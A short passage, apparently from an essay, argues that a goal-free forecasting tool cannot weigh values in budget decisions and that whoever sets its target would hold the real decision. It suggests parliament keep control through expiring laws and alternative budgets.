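A goal-free tool also can't replace people in the part of a decision that Davidson most wants to improve. It can predict the effects of a tax better than they do, but it has no values for weighing jobs against rivers, so it can't correct for its users' selfishness. To hand the budget to such a tool, parliament would have to pass a law requiring the ministry to adopt whichever option has the best forecast for some target. Whoever wrote the target would then be making the decision, possibly for people not yet born. Parliament could make the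 law expire every ten years unless members voted to renew it, and require the ministry to show them at least one budget written for a different aim before each vote.
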